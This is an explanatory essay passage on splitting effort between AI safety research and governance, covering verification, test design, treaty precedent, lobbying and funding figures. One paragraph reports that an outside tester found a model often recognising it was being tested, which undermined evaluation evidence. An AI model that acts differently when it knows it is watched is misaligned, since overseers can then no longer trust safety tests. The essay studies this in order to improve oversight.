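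They judge shared protocols and verification methods to be the easier areas. A common definition of an AI incident, for example, reveals nothing about how to build a model. Verification can confirm a claim without revealing anything else, although designing the equipment may require detailed knowledge of a rival's chips. A partner could also build a way to cheat into the equipment. Developing it openly and paying outsiders to find flaws would make cheating harder.

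Shared infrastructure is riskier because computers bought for safety experiments can also train more powerful models. Tests can be sensitive too. Two governments could safely agree to measure whether a model helps with biological weapons, but the test's marking scheme might list the steps an attacker needs. They could share the test's format and overall result while keeping the questions secret.

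Scientists from rival countries have worked together on such problems before. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests in 1974 but didn't ratify it at the time, partly because they disagreed about how to measure the explosions. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. The two countries signed new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December. In AI safety, Bucknall and colleagues found that Chinese researchers had been American researchers' most frequent foreign co-authors since 2017, though most American work had no foreign authors.

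### When tests and evidence fail

A test can also make governance worse by giving a company an excuse to drop other precautions. Suppose one model in ten would cause a disaster, and precautions would prevent half of those disasters, leaving a 5% risk per model. The company then introduces a test, withholds every model that fails and drops the precautions for every model that passes. If the test catches 80% of dangerous models, the risk falls to 2%. If it catches only 20%, the risk rises to 8%, even though the company can show regulators that every model it released passed the test.

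Safety tests can provide weaker evidence when models recognise them. Casper and Mindermann report that Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that Claude Opus 4.6 often said it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its results couldn't provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Anthropic disclosed this and released the model anyway. A rule that blocks a release only when tests find danger would allow such a release, but a rule that requires positive evidence of safety might not. The choice between these rules is political, but the second is practical only if researchers can produce that evidence.

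Governments may also ignore good evidence. Concern about ozone faded in the early 1980s, when scientific uncertainty seemed hard to reduce and a new American administration opposed regulation. Today, evidence about AI also competes with lobbying. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted over $180 million in gifts from AI developers and wealthy individuals to industry-affiliated political groups before the midterms. The donors don't all want the same thing, since they include Anthropic. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) found that AI-focused campaign groups spent $72.3 million on the elections, including $44.4 million from groups favouring safety rules or other limits on the industry.

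### Where should the next person or dollar go?

No complete count exists of the people and money in either field. The table gives the most useful partial figures.

| Measure | Technical safety | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff at safety organisations, 2022 | About 300 | About 100 |
| Full-time staff at safety organisations, 2025 | About 600 | About 500 |
| Itemised grants, 2023 | $24.6 million | $18.4 million |
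| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | $351 million, including security and training new people | No comparable total |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | Over $1 billion expected, on the same basis | No comparable total |

The staff figures are rough estimates that omit many academics and Chinese groups. They also include some people in governance who work on broader ethical questions. *A genealogy of AI safety*, the source of the 2023 grant data, covers only grants that could be traced individually.

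Coefficient Giving, the largest private funder, reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that its commitments to technical work, security and training doubled between 2024 and 2025. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders whose expected giving for 2026 adds up to about $1.85 billion, though some money is counted twice and many of the figures are guesses. It doesn't separate technical work from governance. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, tied the next wave of donations to AI companies' stock market listings. Anthropic has since listed, so more money may follow.

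These totals don't show where the next person should work, even if we know which limit is larger. In the example of ten developers, suppose six use a method that cuts each one's risk from 2% to 1%. Ignoring the small overlap between risks, the six now contribute 6 percentage points and the other four contribute 8, so the outside actors are the larger problem.

But an engineer who could improve the method so that it removes 52% of the risk instead of 50% would cut the total by 0.24 points. If the same engineer went into policy and raised the chance that one more developer adopts the method by 10 percentage points, the expected cut would be only 0.10 points. A lawyer who could contribute almost nothing to the research might be able to raise that chance by 30 percentage points, for an expected cut of 0.30 points. So the engineer does more good in research and the lawyer does more in policy,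 although outside actors are the larger problem for both.

The two kinds of work also make each other more valuable. If the method removed 90% of the risk, persuading one more developer to use it would cut the total by 1.8 points instead of 1. Any improvement to a method also removes more risk when more developers use it.

Money and people may be scarce in different places. Coefficient Giving says that staff time, not money, is the main limit on its growth, so an experienced grantmaker might add more there than another donor. Some of the scarcest skills are needed in both technical work and governance. Governments need engineers to design tamper-proof chips and run their tests, and a researcher who takes such a job does technical work that makes a rule enforceable.
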